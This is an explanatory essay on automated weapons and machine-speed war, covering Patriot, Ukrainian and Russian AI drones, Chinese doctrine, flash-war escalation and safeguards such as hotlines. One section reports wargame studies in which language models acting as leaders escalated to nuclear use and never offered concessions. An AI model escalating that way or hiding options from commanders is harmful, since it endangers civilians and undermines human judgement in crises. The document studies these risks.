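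Human control also has drawbacks. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force had to authorise every Patriot launch, which often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Hawley writes that this took the Patriot out of combat. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas the Patriot was protecting, so nobody learned how many would have got through.

### Sharing targets in Ukraine

Ukraine's best-known targeting software passes information between people, who decide whether to fire. Delta is a shared digital map that combines reports from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers. Artillery crews use Kropyva, a tablet app, to plot targets and calculate how to aim. GIS Arta uses a target's coordinates to work out which gun, mortar or launcher is best placed to hit it.

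Suppose a drone operator sees a Russian howitzer in a line of trees and marks it on the shared map. GIS Arta might rule out two batteries that are out of range and send the task to a third. That battery's crew uses Kropyva to calculate the gun's direction and elevation, and fires after a commander approves. Units combine the programs in different ways, and their functions overlap.

Press reports in 2022 said GIS Arta had cut the time from spotting a target to firing from about 20 minutes to one. This widely repeated figure did not come from a published test, but it is plausible because the software replaces a series of radio calls. GIS Arta saves time mostly in passing on the target and choosing which gun fires, and a person still has to recognise the target.

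### Drones that finish the attack alone

Most small attack drones need a radio link, which jamming often cuts in the last few hundred metres of the approach. Terminal guidance software lets a drone continue its attack if the link fails. The pilot flies the drone by its camera and selects a vehicle on the screen. The software then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it. Ukrainian companies develop this software separately from the drones so that they can fit it to many models, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

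Ukraine's defence ministry says longer-range drones can navigate without GPS by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images. Near the target, software analyses the live video to recognise military equipment and takes over the final approach (Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026)).

These drones were rare until recently. Breaking Defense (2025) reported in March 2025 that Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that 0.5 per cent of the drones Ukraine bought, or about 10,000, had AI guidance, though she cautioned that the total might be much higher. She thought Ukraine wanted to raise the share to at least 50 per cent that year. In June, Ukraine said that drones which attacked Russian bombers on their airfields had used AI when they lost their signal. Yet the Institute for the Study of War found that neither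 side was using AI drones at scale, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*.

Machines that attack without a person approving each strike were common by 2026. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war in Ukraine, reports that AI guidance spread to short-range drones in 2025 and to medium-range ones in 2026. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine used more than 10,000 of one medium-range model, the Hornet, in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*), or about 110 a day.

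The Hornet drones' hit rate is harder to find. RSIS (2026) reports that analysts identified 130 medium-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026. Dividing this by the number of Hornets would not give a hit rate, because the two counts cover different months, the drones also attack other targets, and many hits probably never appear on video.

Published accuracy figures do not agree. Kirichenko (2025) states that AI raised the hit rate of short-range drones from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent. Breaking Defense reports that AI-guided drones are three or four times as likely to hit as remotely controlled ones, which is possible only if remotely controlled drones hit no more than a third of the time.

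Both could be right in different places, because the benefit of terminal guidance depends on how often jamming cuts the drone's link. Suppose a drone hits 80 per cent of the time when it is guided all the way to the target, and always misses otherwise. If jamming cuts the link in 60 of 100 attacks, terminal guidance raises the number of hits from 32 to 80. If jamming cuts it in only ten, the number rises from 72 to 80. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the larger gain to a unit that faces little jamming and would gain much less.

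Bohdan, a pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and did poorly against moving vehicles. He expected more drones to use fibre-optic cables. Like terminal guidance, a cable lets a drone reach its target despite jamming, but the pilot stays in control until impact.

AI also helps drones intercept other drones. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that Ukrainian interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. Russia launched more than 8,000 such drones and decoys in May, according to Kasapoğlu's Hudson Institute report, *Ukraine's Drone War*. Even 99 AI-assisted interceptions since November would equal only about 1 per cent of the May launches.

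### Drones that choose their own targets

With terminal guidance, a person still chooses the target vehicle, but Russia seems to have gone further. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found a computer that could run recognition software but none of the equipment an operator would need to control the drone.

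The best-documented case is an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated. The drone, a cheap Russian model called the Molniya, flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. An operator had apparently programmed it to fly to the petrol station and find a target there by itself, probably a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

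The evidence comes mainly from Ukrainian officials and experts. They said the computer was unencrypted and its code listed the kinds of object it could attack. Reporters photographed the same type of computer, a commercial Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars, in the wreckage of two other drones, but the Times article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people (Meduza's *NYT* (2026)). The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was flying these drones, but weaker evidence of how the software chose its targets.

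People chose a petrol station in a city and trained the software to look for propane tanks. The drone chose the particular tank and the moment of attack, which makes it an autonomous weapon. A recognition error does not seem to have caused the deaths, since the drone hit a building on the way. But no one could have called off the attack if a bus had pulled into the station.

It was probably not an isolated experiment. Three days earlier, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, had warned that these drones might evade detectors. Ukraine says Russia has tested them there since May. Ukraine is testing its own in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov. A Ukrainian unit had reportedly killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test about two years earlier (Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*).

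Even so, Meduza reports that until then both sides had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had chosen the target. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) considers it plausible that a battlefield will have hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones within a few years. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026) in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*.

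### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers have their own version of hyperwar. They describe war as moving from "mechanized" to "informatized" and then to "intelligentized", with AI built into weapons, planning and command. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon.

Some of these writers expect a "battlefield singularity", the point at which people can no longer keep up with combat between machines and must hand over most decisions. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, brought the idea to English-speaking readers in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). She found that Chinese strategists had been impressed when the program AlphaGo beat a champion Go player in 2016. Go is a poor model of war, though, because both players can see the whole board and neither can use decoys.

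The idea is close to Allen and Husain's and also began as a forecast. In 2018 Zeng Yi, an executive at the state-owned arms maker Norinco, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. By then, only the defensive systems that already existed were commonplace, but the drones over Zaporizhzhia suggest that his prediction may mainly have been too early.

Other Chinese experts worry about poor data, vulnerable networks and inadequate testing, according to Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), which reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own for training software. The Communist Party insists on firm control of the army, which gives it a reason to distrust machines that act alone, but perhaps also a reason to prefer them to officers who might use their own judgement.

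Little is publicly known about how much China's deployed systems do without a person's approval. Its warships carry rapid-fire guns, such as the Type 1130, that do the same job as Phalanx. A Chinese company has advertised armed helicopter drones as autonomous, and the army showed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Neither the advertising nor the parade established whether an officer has to approve each attack.

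### Who does what

The table shows whether people or machines do most of the work at each step of the OODA loop. This is a simplification, because people write the rules and choose the settings in every case.

| Mission | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a missile, automatic mode | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless the crew stops it | Machine |
| Patriot against a ballistic missile, automatic mode | Machine | Machine, with checks by the crew | Machine, unless the crew stops it | Machine |
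| Patriot against an aircraft, semi-automatic mode | Machine | Both | Person | Machine |
| Ukrainian artillery using shared maps | Both | Mostly people | Person | People, with software to aim |
| Short-range drone with terminal guidance | Person, through a camera | Person | Person | Machine, at the end |
| Russian Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, as Ukraine describes it | Machine | Machine | Person chooses the place, machine the object | Machine |
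| Ukrainian naval drone | Person, through a camera | Person | Person | Person, by remote control |
| US strike on a building, using Maven | Both | Both | Person | People and guided weapons |

Militaries generally automate attacks most when there is little time to respond and the target is easy to identify. Phalanx has seconds to stop an object that is hard to mistake for anything else. An attack on a building can usually wait, and finding out who is inside may take days, so people still decide whether to strike. The case for automation can also vary within one weapon. Patriot crews have a stronger reason to use the automatic mode against a ballistic missile than against an aircraft that could be friendly.

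The Molniya does not fit the pattern. Its target, a petrol station, could not move, so the attack did not require a decision within seconds. Russia removed the operator because a drone without a radio link cannot be jammed and is harder to detect.

Ukraine's naval drones, by contrast, have remained under their operators' control through satellite links. By Kasapoğlu's count, they have helped to destroy or damage about 30 per cent of the Russian naval forces centred on the Black Sea Fleet. He considers human control an advantage, because people could adapt to changing conditions and Ukraine did not have to wait for a fully autonomous system. A drone boat travelling at 30 knots needs about five hours to get from Odesa to Sevastopol, which gives its operator plenty of time to think. If Russia learned to cut the satellite links, Ukraine would have the same reason to automate its boats that Russia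 had to automate the Molniya, even though the operators would have just as much time to think.

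## Could war at machine speed escalate out of control?

It could, although no known war has escalated this way. The most direct evidence comes from one wargame in 2020. Studies of language models show that software can recommend dangerous escalation in a crisis, but that is a different problem from machines fighting too fast for people to stop them. The United States and China have endorsed human control over the most serious military decisions, but they have no shared way to halt a fight between their machines.

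### The flash-war argument

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that this could happen within decades if competition pushes armed forces to automate far more than missile defence. CNAS, where Scharre works, warned in 2021 that such a war could also be difficult to end. A government might agree to a ceasefire but have no way to send the order to drones that fly without a radio link.

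Scharre compares such escalation to "flash crashes" on financial markets. On 6 May 2010 a fund used a program to sell about $4 billion of futures contracts tied to US share prices. US regulators later found that the program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The crash wiped out about $1 trillion in market value, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, though prices recovered most of their losses that afternoon.

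The fund's program followed its instructions, and the danger came from how it interacted with other programs. Armed forces face the same problem, because they can test their own software but not how it will interact with the enemy's.

The comparison with markets is weaker because trading is easier to stop than fighting. In 2010 the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and regulators later added circuit breakers that halt trading in individual shares. Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields have no such fail-safes. Nobody has authority over both sides in a war the way an exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it. Exchanges also cancelled some of the most absurd trades afterwards, but military losses can't be reversed that way.

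Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trading order arrives within a fraction of a second, while a missile travelling at one kilometre per second needs five minutes to cover 300 kilometres. Trading programs can resell the same contract many times, but a force can fire each missile only once. The risk is probably greatest where forces are already close together, or in cyberspace, where attacks arrive almost instantly and do not use up ammunition.

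### How a crisis could get worse

A false alarm can start a war without any interaction between machines. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Radar operators saw nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do.

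His interviewer objected that modern language models can reason about whether an attack makes sense. That is a fair point, and a current model with all of Petrov's information might well reach his conclusion. But it would need to know that the satellites were new and unproven, and someone would have to let it question their warning.

Two systems reacting to each other can turn a small mistake into a large battle. In an invented example, a fault makes one side launch ten drones, and each side's software answers every attack within five seconds, using 50 per cent more drones than it faces. The tenth reply comes within 50 seconds of the mistake and involves about 577 drones, though nobody chose a battle of that size. If both programs replied with half as many drones as they faced, the whole exchange would involve fewer than 20.

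Leaders may also have less time to think, even if people approve every attack. US and Chinese security experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball writes that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out creative ways to end the crisis.

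Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, warned in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026) that AI could speed up decisions and shape what commanders believe to be true. He considers this kind of influence potentially more dangerous than giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons. On this view, a targeting system could affect a nuclear crisis without being connected to a nuclear weapon.

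Fear of being struck first could make leaders act before they are sure an attack is under way. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear missiles and expects 60 to survive a surprise attack. Its leaders can wait to see whether a warning is real. If they come to believe that the enemy's AI can find all but five of the missiles, they have a strong reason to "launch on warning", before the incoming missiles land. They might do so even if the enemy's software works badly, as long as they believe it works well.

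The same fear can lead a state to build autonomous weapons that are not especially fast. An earlier RAND paper describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear drone designed to cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour and retaliate after an American first strike. It needs some autonomy because communicating underwater is difficult. A weapon that survives a first strike may reduce the pressure to launch early, but it might be hard to recall.

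### A wargame with automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame about a future conflict in East Asia in which the United States, China and other countries have autonomous systems. Players could choose how much their systems did without human approval, and some gave them more autonomy to show resolve.

The speed of these systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. In one case, systems in autonomous mode responded to an unforeseen situation with force that the people in charge did not want to use. This closely matches the flash-war argument. But this was a single game with imaginary machines, so the result partly reflects what the people running it assumed the machines would do. The game shows that such escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is. Wong and colleagues recommended wargaming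 more scenarios.

The players' use of autonomy as a signal is worrying because the threat works by giving up control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Kenneth Payne, 2026) cites a recent experiment suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. A leader who switches on an autonomous mode to prevent a war could therefore make an accidental one more likely. The signal may also fail if another machine receives it. A Sasakawa Peace Foundation article on the RAND game notes that machines will have to deter each other, and a program may not recognise a warning shot as a warning.

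### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also asked language models to play national leaders. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), tested five models that are now long out of date. In each game, a single model ran eight imaginary countries and chose their actions over 14 turns. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most extreme.

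In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in an imagined US-China crisis. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, with a total of 329 turns. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself. The models led two nuclear superpowers and chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. Each model also announced what it intended to do, but could then do something else.

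| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages are based on small numbers. Each model had 14 chances to escalate, counting both sides of the game it played against itself, so GPT-5.2's 14 per cent means two cases. Both sides made nuclear threats or similar signals in 95 per cent of the games, but that figure does not measure how often they used nuclear weapons.

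No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was the turn on which the game would end, and it did not give the model less time to think. The result fits a leader who is about to lose for good better than one under time pressure, with only minutes to read a warning. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so Payne could not fully isolate the deadline's effect.

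Payne also built accidents into the game. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintentional. Payne's main text attributes both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars to such accidents, though three footnotes describe them as the model's own choices. According to the main text, the model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the accidents turned these choices into all-out war.

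Small changes to a model's instructions can greatly affect how much it escalates. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier study's wargame substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging for a force that sets up its software carefully. But the rates in the table depend partly on the setup, and careless instructions could probably make a model more aggressive. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation, which should give a broader picture than a game about winning a crisis.

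These simulations can show what advice a model tends to give when researchers ask it to act as a leader. An officer who asked a model for options might not notice if it left out every concession, which supports Kimball's worry about menus of options.

These simulations cannot show how often a real command system would escalate. Real leaders have other advisers, can reject a model's advice and know that people will die. A model may respond as if the exercise were a game, especially one with winners and losers. The simulations also proceed in turns, so they do not test whether machines would act too fast for people to supervise them.

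### Could AI calm a crisis?

Better information could prevent a war from starting by mistake. Scharre accepts a legitimate case for AI in nuclear warning systems, because it could give leaders more time and more reliable information. Suppose a president has 12 minutes before missiles might land, and staff need eight of them to compare the satellite and radar data. If software does this in one minute, the president has 11 minutes to think instead of four. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), at Sandia National Laboratories, likewise argue that AI could strengthen deterrence in space by helping leaders assess threats faster.

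Johnson, the critic of the popular OODA loop, argues instead that AI decision tools will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human critical thinking, empathy and intuition. Whether they do depends on how leaders use them. A program that checked the warning against radar would have helped Petrov, but one that recommended a launch might have led him to dismiss his doubts.

Target-recommendation systems also leave political decisions to people. In the Iran war, software may have helped US forces strike faster, but political leaders decided to start the war and could order a ceasefire. This is a good reason to distinguish a high tempo from a flash war. Still, officers can escalate a war through many small approvals. An officer may approve a strike on a radar that looks like an ordinary air-defence target, but the enemy may also use that radar to watch for nuclear missiles.

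Slow decisions do not guarantee peace either. In 1914 European governments had more than a month between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and the outbreak of a general war. The United States and Britain spent months arguing for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, partly on the basis of weapons that did not exist. More time might not have corrected either mistake.

Time gives leaders a chance to change their minds. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings, and Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that many of them had first favoured. If he had needed to decide within minutes, he would have been more likely to choose the air strike.

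### Safeguards

The most widely accepted safeguard is to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Renshaw and Hunnicutt report in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that the two leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use them in November 2024. But Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) finds that governments have not formally committed to barring AI from making launch decisions. Kimball calls the principle of human control necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold each other to it.

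Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The word "major" also leaves a gap, since a flash war could begin with two patrol drones and become major before anyone had launched an operation.

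On the same day, the United States, China and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement set out no steps for managing those risks. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired in February.

Hotlines have made more progress. In May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposed an AI hotline. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which both governments confirmed in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). However, the summit did not produce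 a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

A hotline could help a government explain that an attack was an accident. It would be too slow to stop the hypothetical drone exchange, in which the tenth reply came after 50 seconds, but it might keep leaders from ordering the next attack themselves.

Pauses built into the systems could take effect at machine speed. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls on all nuclear-armed states to review their safeguards with AI in mind. No major power has publicly agreed with a rival to build in such pauses. Verifying an agreement would be hard, because a state could remove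 a pause with a software update that its rival never saw.

A force can limit its own machines without waiting for a treaty. In the drone example, if one side's replies were 50 per cent larger than the attack it faced and the other side's were 50 per cent smaller, the exchange would die out, because each full round would be three-quarters the size of the last. A more practical rule would let machines shoot down incoming weapons but require a person to approve any attack on the ships or bases that launched them. But the enemy might launch again while that person was deciding, so a commander would be most tempted to drop the rule during a heavy attack.
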